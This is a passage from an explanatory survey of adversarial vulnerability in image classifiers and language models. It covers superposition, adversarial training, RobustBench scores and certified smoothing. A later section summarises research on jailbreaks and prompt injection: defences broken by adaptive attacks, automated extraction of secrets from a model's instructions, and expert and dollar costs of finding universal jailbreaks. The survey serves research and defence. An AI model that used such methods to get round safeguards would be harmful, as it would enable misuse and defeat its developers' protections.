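The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. On ImageNet, the figures were more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for the network and about 20 for the photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, showed the same pattern. Its region for a string of random letters was as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

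The link to adversarial examples is distance. If the "truck" region extends in almost every dimension, a picture of a frog is never far from it. The squared distance between two random points with coordinates from 0 to 1 averages 1/6 per dimension, or 512 in 3,072 dimensions. If one of the points is replaced with a filled ellipsoid that extends in $d$ of the $D$ dimensions, the ellipsoid can reach towards the other point in those $d$ dimensions, while the remaining ones still contribute $(D-d)/6$. With $d = 20$, the squared distance is about 509. With $d = 3{,}060$, it is 2, plus any gap left because the ellipsoid is too small. In simulations, the total fell from about 500 to about 50.

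The argument gives the direction of the change to the input more than its size. A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, but the standard CIFAR-10 budget allows an L2 length of at most 1.7. The ellipsoid alone would therefore not make an attack succeed, so the argument depends on the measured distances.

Salvatore and colleagues measured the region belonging to each class in 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The more robust networks had regions with lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. Random starting points also lay further from these networks' regions, with the squared distance rising from near zero to about 600. Samples from nearly all the regions looked like noise to a person. Recognisable horses, dogs and deer appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the smallest regions.

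A network's output changes continuously, so any image it accepts at more than 90% confidence is surrounded by a small region of images it also accepts, and this region extends in all 3,072 dimensions. The same is true of people, who still see a cat after a little noise has been added to the photograph. The regions differ in how far they extend, not in their number of dimensions. Comparing everything a network accepts with a collection of clean photographs probably exaggerates the difference between machine and human.

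The evidence from the 18 networks is also correlational. None of their designers had tried to shrink these regions, so a smaller region could be a by-product of whatever made the network robust. The correlation is loose in places. One network with 43% robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for frogs, nearly as high as that of the network with zero robust accuracy.

### Features that share dimensions

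A network layer with 512 units holds 512 numbers, and many researchers think that networks represent a feature, such as "fur" or "wheel", as a direction in the space of those numbers. Only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another. If the layer represents more than 512 features, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps rarely matter because most features are absent from most inputs.

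Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the cost as follows. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$ of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The network's reading of one feature includes interference from the features that overlap with it. Suppose "wheel" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 other features. An ordinary picture without wheels might contain five of them at full strength, which adds 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 to the "wheel" reading. The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.3. An attacker raises all 200 features by 0.1 each, which no ordinary picture does, and adds 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.0, so the network registers a wheel at full strength. Raising "wheel" itself by 0.1 would have added only 0.1. The arithmetic is the same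 as in the linear model, but with features in place of pixels, and the attacker can do this at every layer.

Elhage and colleagues suggested this link in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested it further on a small network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructs them. When every feature is always present, such a network leaves out the features that don't fit instead of using superposition. As features become rarer, it stores more of them. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks that differed only in how often features appeared. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more damage an attack did to its reconstruction, except that vulnerability dipped when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs.

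In the reverse experiment, adversarial training made the toy networks store fewer features per dimension. The average overlap between features was about twice as high in a non-robust network as in a robust one.

Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so nobody can count the overlaps. Gorton and Lewis instead trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of ResNet18, a small ImageNet classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activity from a few separate features at a time. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust versions of ResNet18, as one would expect if those versions packed their features less tightly. Adversarial inputs also switched on more features. In the last stage, an average of 126 features were active on clean pictures and 351 after a repeated-step attack.

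This is suggestive, but a network's activity would also be easier to reconstruct if it varied in fewer directions, whether or not the network's features overlapped less. Gorton and Lewis changed the robustness of ResNet18 and measured a proxy for superposition. The most important test would be to change superposition itself and see whether robustness changes, but they could not do this.

Stevinson and colleagues used a task whose correct answer they could always recompute. Each input contains one group of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network has to pass its information through a narrow layer. When this layer had fewer dimensions than there were classes, attacks succeeded, and the changes they made to the input closely matched those predicted from how the classes overlapped in the layer. The cosine similarity between predicted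 and actual changes was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random changes score 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network represented the classes at right angles, so they did not overlap. In 1,000 attempts at each limit they set on the size of the change, no attack changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

They also give the most specific explanation of why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes were uncorrelated, two networks with different random starting values arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks all learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

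Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, a type of image classifier, by inserting a narrow layer just before the final decision. When this layer had 2 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89. With 10 dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded on the wider networks, so something other than overlap in the last layer must have made them vulnerable, possibly overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, but say they have not shown that it is necessary.

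### Decisions that use only a sliver of the difference

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, compare a neural network under attack with an optimal classifier under attack. They object to the usual comparison, between changes chosen by an attacker and random ones, because even the best possible classifier is less robust to chosen changes, so that gap is not unique to neural networks.

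In one case that has been studied, the optimal classifier assigns an input to the class of the nearest known example. To fool it, an attacker has to move the input at least halfway to an example of another class. But a network may respond to only one direction, which lies at some angle $\theta$ to the line between the two examples. The attacker then needs to move the input only about $|\cos\theta|$ times as far. At 60 degrees that is half the distance, and at 89 degrees it is less than 2%.

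Their central theorem shows how bad the angle can get. It considers $d$ random directions in a $d$-dimensional space, with each input built by adding or subtracting every direction, which gives $2^d$ inputs. The label depends only on whether the last direction was added or subtracted. A linear network that gives exactly +1 or −1 on all of these inputs must ignore the other $d-1$ directions, so it can respond only along the single line at right angles to them all. The last direction has length about $\sqrt{d}$, but because random directions overlap, only a piece of length about 1 lies along that line. An attacker can therefore flip the answer with a change whose size does not grow with $d$, while the distance between the classes grows as $\sqrt{d}$. The network has about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the best possible robustness.

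An earlier paper from the same line of work, *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019), gave a looser version of the idea, in which a digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to 10 scores and an attacker needs to disturb only the information that survives. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, by Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues, reaches a compatible result from research on shrinking networks. It finds that certain kinds of compressibility create a few highly sensitive directions inside a network, which attackers can exploit.

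Gao and colleagues ran small experiments. They trained linear networks on their artificial data with $d = 12$, and in nine out of ten runs the angle was close to the prediction. For real photographs, they used a large ImageNet classifier and four pictures of English springer spaniels, each paired with the most similar picture of an Afghan hound. An attack needed a change only about 6% to 8% as long as half the distance between the two pictures. The predicted length of the change varied from about 2.8 to 7.6, but the attack found a change of about 5.8 every time. The theory therefore predicted the rough size of the change correctly, but not the differences between pictures. Gao and colleagues suggest that the attack may not have found the smallest change.

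There are also reasons to be cautious about the comparison with an optimal classifier. In the theorem, that classifier compares the input with all $2^d$ examples, which is infeasible when $d$ is large, so a network's shortfall does not show that a better network could be trained. For photographs, nobody knows the optimal classifier, and the distance between photographs of two particular dogs is a crude substitute. A two-page version of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

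### Which explanations compete

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers changed by experiment | What they only correlated or calculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-linearity | One gradient step is almost the best attack | The type of model: RBF networks were wrong but unsure | Robust networks have fewer bends, which counts against it |
| Brittle predictive patterns | Adversarial changes carry real information about classes | Training pictures and their labels | Designs that learn more from relabelled pictures are easier to fool by transfer |
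| Too little data or capacity | More examples or parameters allow more robustness | Data and network size, mostly together with adversarial training | Bounds for idealised data |
| Oversized regions | Robust accuracy rises as the participation ratio falls | Only the dimension of a simulated ellipsoid | Region size and robustness in 18 networks |
| Superposition | Less overlap means fewer successful attacks | Overlap in toy networks; width of the last layer in image classifiers | How well autoencoders rebuild the activity of ResNet18 |
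| Feature compression | Attack length shrinks with the cosine of the angle | Nothing in a real network | Angles and attack lengths in small networks and a few pictures |

Several of these explanations can be true together. Superposition, for example, describes how a network might store a brittle pattern. In Gorton and Lewis's interpretation of the relabelling experiment, the attack activates overlapping combinations of useful features, so a new network can learn something useful from them. The compression theorem is also closely related, but its overlapping directions are in the data, and the network has only two classes to tell apart. The fragility it describes does not depend on storing too many features in too few dimensions.

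Researchers disagree about whether brittleness is a property of the data or of the network. Ilyas and colleagues argue that the faint texture is brittle in any network that uses it, because a small change reverses it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and brittle in another. Gao and colleagues also attribute brittleness to the network, and suggest that a "non-robust" feature may be only the part of a robust feature that the network happens to use.

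An experiment with two networks would do much to settle this. Both would be trained on the same photographs without adversarial training and reach similar clean accuracy, but one would have much less superposition. That network should have clearly higher robust accuracy if overlap is the main cause, and about the same robust accuracy as the other if brittle patterns in the data are the main cause. Nobody has managed this yet, because there is no known way to control superposition throughout a real network.

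The theory of oversized regions needs a similar test, which may be easier to run. Researchers could train a network to stop classifying noise as cats and trucks, without showing it any altered photographs, until its participation ratio fell to the level of the robust networks. If its robust accuracy stayed near zero, the size of the region would be a symptom of the network's vulnerability rather than its cause. An existing result hints that this training would be difficult. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to reject random noise perfectly, but a single gradient step from the noise still fooled it.

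## Why defences have not closed the gap

Developers can defend a network without establishing why it is fragile. The most successful defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the network trains throughout on images altered to fool it. On CIFAR-10, this has raised robust accuracy from zero to about 74%, but further gains have been much harder to achieve. Language models are even harder to defend because nobody has a good definition of a small change to a prompt.

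### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss under attack, $R_{\text{attack}}(\theta)$. That loss contains a maximum over the attacker's permitted changes, so the developer has to minimise a maximum. The attacker chooses the changes after seeing the developer's parameters.

A training program approximates this by alternating between altering the pictures and updating the network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical recipe. For each picture in a batch of 1,024 or 2,048, the program starts at a random point within the 8/255 budget and takes ten PGD steps of 2/255, while the parameters stay fixed. It then keeps the altered pictures fixed and takes one ordinary training step to lower the loss on them. That step changes the network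 slightly, so the next batch needs a fresh attack. A network trained on a stored set of adversarial pictures could learn to resist those pictures and still misclassify new ones.

Lowering the loss on one altered picture can lower the worst-case loss over all permitted changes. If we plot the loss against a single parameter, with one curve for each permitted change $\delta$, the worst-case loss is the upper edge of all the curves. At the network's current parameter value, one curve is on top, and the upper edge has the same slope as that curve. A step that lowers the top curve therefore lowers the worst case too, at least until another curve becomes the highest. This works only if the attack finds the top curve or one close to it, so training against a weak attack may produce a network that resists only weak attacks.

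The extra computation comes from the inner search, because every PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy for a different reason. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, the faint texture was a better guide than ear shape until an attacker reversed it. The training teaches the network to ignore the texture and rely on the ears. This makes the network harder to fool, but on unaltered pictures it makes mistakes that the texture would have prevented.

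Developers can adjust the balance between robustness and clean accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used a popular loss called TRADES, which is the sum of two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture, and the second measures how much the network's answer changes when the picture is attacked. A number $\beta$, which they set to 5, multiplies the second term. Raising $\beta$ makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered pictures.

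### How far the scores have risen

The RobustBench leaderboard covers adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from its early days. The table gives some of the leading results at the 8/255 budget.

| Year | Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | the standard 50,000 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | plus extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | plus extra photographs, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
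| 2023 | plus 50 million computer-generated pictures | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | plus 300 million computer-generated pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first improvement in the table added 15 percentage points, while the last added 3 and took six times as many generated pictures as the one before it. Bunzel, writing in July 2026, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the top score had not changed in two years. Progress may have stalled, or many researchers may simply have moved on to language models.

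The leader in Bunzel's comparison is a different model, which scored 75.28% against AutoAttack. A better attack has since lowered that figure.

### Scores that fell when the attack fitted the defence

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) built the 75.28% model in *MeanSparse* by adding an operation to the 73.71% network from the last row of the table. The operation removes small variations in the network's internal values around their averages. The researchers reasoned that these variations contribute little to correct answers but carry much of the effect of an attack.

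RobustBench now lists the model at 73.10%, slightly below the network it was built from. The added operation turns a whole range of values into one value, so its slope there is zero, which is another case of gradient masking. The attack that lowered the score avoids this problem by computing slopes with a smoother operation substituted, then trying the resulting picture on the real network. When Amini and colleagues added their operation to another network, it scored 72.08% under AutoAttack but 68.94% under the adapted attack, below the 71.07% listed for the network without the operation. These results don't prove that the operation does harm, since the modified networks were tested against an extra attack, but they leave no good evidence that it helps.

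Other entries have fallen further. One defence based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% once testers also tried adversarial pictures computed on the network it started from. Another, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after testers repeated two of the attacks from new starting points. Two defences near the bottom of the list, which appeared at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020, score below 0.3% under AutoAttack alone, compared with 0.0% for an ordinary network.

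These cases share the same order of moves. The loss under attack is defined with the attacker choosing last. When researchers test a new defence against a fixed list of attacks, the defender chooses last, so a defence can score well just by hindering the attacks on that list. A researcher who tries twenty variations and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select for this without intending to.

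A defence is best tested with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence, but designing one takes skill and time. RobustBench points out that adaptive attacks cannot, by definition, be standardised. It therefore restricts which kinds of model may enter, runs AutoAttack on all of them, and lowers a model's published score whenever somebody finds a better attack. Its scores for plain adversarially trained networks have held up well.

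### Guarantees from random noise

A proof of robustness would end this cycle of defence and attack. The best-known way to get one for a large network is randomised smoothing, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every colour value in each copy, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

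Suppose the network gives the leading label to a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half. Then no change to the picture with an L2 length below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the system's answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

The proof uses the fact that when an attacker moves the picture a short distance, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it and still mostly overlaps the old cloud. This limits how far the share of copies labelled "frog" can fall. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates "frog" from everything else and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. The share after a change of length $r$ is then $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which falls to one half when $r = R$.

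With $\sigma = 0.25$ and a share of 90%, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. A change of length 0.25 could reduce the share from 90% to 61% but could not change the answer. Covering the usual L2 budget of 0.5 requires a share of 97.7%. The argument does not depend on how the network works or how the attacker searches, so gradient masking does not affect it.

The L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 1.7. The system has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, one could be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 0.95, too small to cover this budget. More noise would enlarge the radius, but it would also obscure the frog, and the network would start to misclassify unaltered pictures.

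The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. It does not cover a rotated picture, a sticker on a stop sign or any other change longer than $R$. It relies on sampling, so it has a small chance of being wrong, and it requires thousands of runs of the network for a single picture.

Other methods prove robustness by calculating limits on what each layer can output. RobustBench includes one such model for CIFAR-10, from 2020. It has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, and AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. No other defence on that list has a robust accuracy known with nearly as much certainty, but this model classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

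### What robustness costs on ordinary pictures

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which hides how much lower their clean accuracy is than that of ordinary networks. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of each of the 186 robust models with that of the best ordinary model on the same dataset, and with that of an ordinary model of the same or a similar design. The gaps are averages, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred categories.

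| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to similar design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

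The last column is the better estimate of how much adversarial training itself lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, because the best ordinary models often have newer designs or far more training data. In the first row, the gap means roughly 12 mistakes per 100 unaltered pictures instead of 5. About half of these comparisons use a related design because nobody has published a figure for the exact one. Keeping only the exact matches changes the four gaps to 7.9, 4.0, 14.0 and 8.5 points. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

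Some captions in Bunzel's paper conflict with its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the RobustBench leaderboard lists many above 90%, and the paper's tables match the leaderboard.

On the first row, the smallest gap to the best ordinary model is 4.3 points. The system with that gap combines an ordinary network with a robust one, and reaches 95.23% accuracy on clean inputs and 68.06% under attack. The robust network alone is slightly more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on clean inputs, so the combination mostly trades robustness for clean accuracy.

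### Whether the trade-off is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data no classifier can have high accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial inputs. In its example, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Many weak features are each only slightly correlated with the label.

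In a simple example, a classifier can use one strong feature, which has a size of 1 and gives the right label 95% of the time, and 10,000 independent weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move that average from +0.03 to −0.03, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely affects the strong feature. A classifier that relies on the weak features therefore has 99.9% clean accuracy but almost no robustness, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

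Nor can a cleverer classifier combine the two. Suppose it has a clean accuracy of 99%. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can afford to fail on at most a fifth of these. On the other four fifths it must side with the weak features against the strong one. Now the attacker takes an input on which the strong feature is right and reverses the weak ones. The result looks exactly like an input of the opposite class on which the strong feature is wrong, so the classifier sides with the weak features again, and this time it is mistaken. At most a fifth of the 95% survive, which is 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and the clean error is $\delta$, then

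$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof is sound, but it applies to photographs only if they resemble the example. Tsipras and colleagues say they assumed data for which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. People seem to be a counterexample for photographs, since they recognise frogs well and an 8/255 change rarely misleads them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use brittle patterns that people ignore.

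Even if photographs did resemble the example, the bound would not explain today's scores. A clean accuracy of 93.68% means an error of 6.32%, and 19 times that is more than 100%, so the bound places no limit on robust accuracy. The best networks are also failing for some other reason.

Experiments on the amount of training data have given different results. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve clean accuracy when training examples are scarce, because it works like extra data, but lowers it once there are enough examples. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10 this loss of accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, which suggests that it might vanish with unlimited data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) argues that more data can also widen the gap. These results are compatible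 if the outcome depends on the data and the budget, as one would expect from the example with weak features.

Between 2018 and 2024, clean accuracy on the leaderboard rose by 6.5 points while robust accuracy rose by almost 30, so the trade-off between the two was clearly not fixed. But at every stage an ordinary network of similar design would have done better on unaltered pictures. Later work has found the same pattern with other models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 229 models on seven datasets for *PRBench* and found that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and widens the gap between performance on training pictures and on new ones. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes the trade-off in models that connect images with text, and proposes a method that loses much less clean accuracy than standard adversarial training.

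Zhang and colleagues also measured a weaker form of robustness, the probability that the answer stays right after a random change within the budget. This matters more than the worst case if the threat is a dirty lens rather than an attacker. Networks trained on random changes keep more of their accuracy on unaltered inputs and do well on this measure, but they lose protection against changes chosen by an attacker. Adversarial training improved robustness to both kinds of change.

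### How much more scale could achieve

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger networks and more data would finish the job. They trained hundreds of CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities, then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect generated data it reduces to

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results ($\beta$ here is unrelated to the one in TRADES). The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow. The term $E$ stays. Translated into accuracy, it puts a ceiling on robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting near it would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

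Bartoldson and colleagues' best network used a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so their prediction extrapolates the formula almost a billionfold. It also assumes today's training methods. The researchers say progress will have to come from better methods, which could change the formula's constants.

They then examined the 2,629 test pictures on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, to find the cause of the ceiling. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked pictures. They judged 727 invalid, meaning the attack had left no clear picture of the original object. On about two fifths of these, most of the human labellers made the same mistake as the network. If people would label all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.5%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

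A change of 8/255 is not always small when the pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and a perfect score on this test would be a bad sign. Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human figure to 96.5%. The human figures are probably too high, because only three team members were tested and nobody computed an attack against them. Still, the invalid pictures explain only part of the shortfall, since the network also fails on about 1,900 pictures that people can mostly still recognise.

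### One stream for instructions and data

Language models also have this problem, in a form that is harder to define. A conventional database program can receive a command and a customer's name through separate channels, which prevents it from running the name as a command. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the web page to be summarised as a single sequence of tokens, and it processes all of them with the same parameters.

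A model that reads a web page may follow a sentence in it that is worded as an instruction. In prompt injection, somebody places text where a model will read it, to change what the model does. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Many writers also use "prompt injection" for a user's attempts to override a developer's instructions.

Developers put special markers between the parts of the sequence and train the model to give some parts more authority. This helps, but the priority is a learned tendency, like the tendency to call a certain picture a frog, and an attacker can search for inputs on which it fails. There is also no perturbation budget, because a stranger's email can contain any words. Nobody can therefore calculate robust accuracy over every permitted change, and nobody has a proof like the one for smoothing that covers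 them all.

Like earlier defences for image models, defences for language models have looked strong in their original evaluations and then failed against later attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks succeeded in over 90% of attempts against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

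*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) compares nine configurations on one narrow task. The researchers gave a model three invented secrets, such as a password, and instructions to act as an assistant. An automated attacker then tried to extract the secrets, making ten attempts per round and adjusting to the replies. One configuration had no defence. Four relied on wording, such as adding security rules or marking the user's text as data. One screened the user's messages, one checked the model's replies, and two combined several methods.

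Without a defence, the model revealed the secrets almost at once. Message screening lasted 39 rounds, and written security rules lasted 49. The two best defences based on wording lasted 247 and 277 rounds before the model revealed all three secrets. After 25 rounds, the model with the 277-round defence had leaked only a fragment of its instructions, so a short test would have made that defence look strong. Only two configurations lasted all 500 rounds. In both, ordinary program code searched each reply for the secret text and blocked any match. Deep and colleagues ran each three times, with 5,000 attempts per run, and recorded no leak.

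A filter of this kind has an advantage, because the wording of a request can't change how a text search works. But the count of zero leaks is weaker evidence than it looks, because Deep and colleagues detected leaks with the same sort of exact text search that the filter used. As they acknowledge, both would have missed a reply that gave away a secret in different words. Most of them also work for a company that sells this kind of testing. The filter was also given the exact text to search for. Nobody can list every sentence that would help someone make a weapon, so for that purpose developers have to use other trained models as filters, and attackers can try to fool those too.

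These objections do not undermine the more general lesson that limiting a model's access and permissions reduces what an attacker gains by fooling it, without making the model more robust. A model cannot leak a secret it never receives, and an attacker cannot make it send money if it lacks permission to do so.

### Security measured in hours and dollars

Even if every defence can fail, researchers can still measure how much effort it takes to break one. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems, does this in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, and they found one in every system whose safeguards they tested.

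The effort needed to break a model varied widely. For requests about biological weapons and similar misuse, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one leading model and over 7 hours to break another released six months later. The same model could be well defended on one subject and poorly on another. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the institute's researchers, reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models whose parameters anyone can download were far easier to break, because the user can switch off any outside filter.

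More capable models were not reliably safer. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack and found that the scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company put into its defences, which included separate models that monitor conversations. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to protect, because a strict filter blocks fewer legitimate questions. In other subjects, a strict filter wrongly refuses more requests, just as making an image classifier more robust can cause it to misclassify more ordinary images.

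FAR.AI, a research non-profit in California, measures the effort of an attack in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four models in July 2026 on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 attacks by combining known techniques at random and 500 more with expert guidance. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one subject.

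| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The dollar figure is roughly the cost of testing one attack multiplied by the number of attempts an attacker would expect to need for one success. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of 1,000 attacks succeeded, so an attacker would expect to need about 16 attempts. No attacks succeeded against the two strongest models, so the figure for them is only a lower limit. Someone who fails 1,000 times in a row can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 such attacks would work, but the true share could be 2 in 1,000 or zero.

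The estimates depend on the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) explains that they measure how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's own tools, not what anyone would pay for it. An expert would need far fewer attempts on the weaker models, as the table shows, though the expert's time would also cost money. Timm and colleagues left out all methods that adjust to the target's replies. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had announced an automated method of this type that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its findings are compatible with FAR.AI's zeros, which show that cheap, widely known attacks had stopped working on two models. That is a real improvement, but it does not show that the two models are secure.

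Measuring a defence by the time and money needed to break it makes sense when the defender only has to make an attack not worth the trouble. Safes are rated in a similar way, by how long they resist a drill. But each safe has to be drilled separately, whereas one person can find a universal jailbreak and post it online for everyone else to use with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. A determined attacker can also choose whichever model is easiest to break, so spending by the most careful companies protects the public only against misuse that less protected models cannot yet assist.

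Measurements of a model's safeguards also go out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues found that all ten of the universal biology attacks that experts had discovered in Grok 4.3 failed on Grok 4.5, but the newer model was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3, or more so, in the other four areas. Testers therefore have to measure each new model's safeguards from scratch.

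## How a skew in training data becomes a rule in the network

A network can also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Training lowers the network's average loss on the training examples, so it reinforces any pattern that helps predict their labels. Some of these patterns come from how people collected and labelled the data rather than from the task itself, and the network may apply them to every new case as if they were rules.

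### How data comes to be skewed

The most familiar problem is that the training sample underrepresents some groups. In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) mention face recognition systems that fail for women with darker skin and a pneumonia classifier that works only on X-rays from certain hospitals. A group with few examples has little influence on the average loss, and those examples may not cover the variety within the group.

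Labels can be skewed even when the sample is balanced. If moderators mark slang from one community as abusive more often than similar remarks in standard English, a network trained on their labels will tend to do the same. Labels may also contain more mistakes for one group, which makes that group's pattern harder to learn.

In many datasets, the label is a past decision or depends on one. A lender's records show who repaid, but only for the applicants it approved. Suppose loan officers approved 80% of qualified men and 60% of equally qualified women. A network that predicts their decisions perfectly will also approve qualified women at the lower rate. Its test accuracy will be 100%, because the test labels are the same officers' decisions.

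A spurious feature, or shortcut, predicts the label in the training data but has no connection to the task, like the water behind a waterbird in a photo. A proxy is a feature from which a protected attribute, such as race, can be inferred. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode is a proxy for race, so deleting the race column from a table of loan applications does not stop a network from treating races differently.

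The remedy depends on where the skew came from. Collecting more examples helps if a group was missing from the sample, but if a lender's past decisions were biased, adding more of them to the training data does not remove the bias.

### A shortcut followed through training

Two features are enough to show how training turns a skew into a rule. Let the label $y$ be +1 or −1, and let a spurious attribute $a$, also +1 or −1, agree with it 95% of the time. In the bird photographs, $y$ would be the kind of bird and $a$ the background. The input is $(y, 2a)$. The core feature, which really determines the label, has size 1, and the spurious feature has size 2, much as a background can fill more of a photograph than the bird does. The model adds up the two features with adjustable weights,

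$$\text{score} = w_1 \cdot y + w_2 \cdot 2a$$

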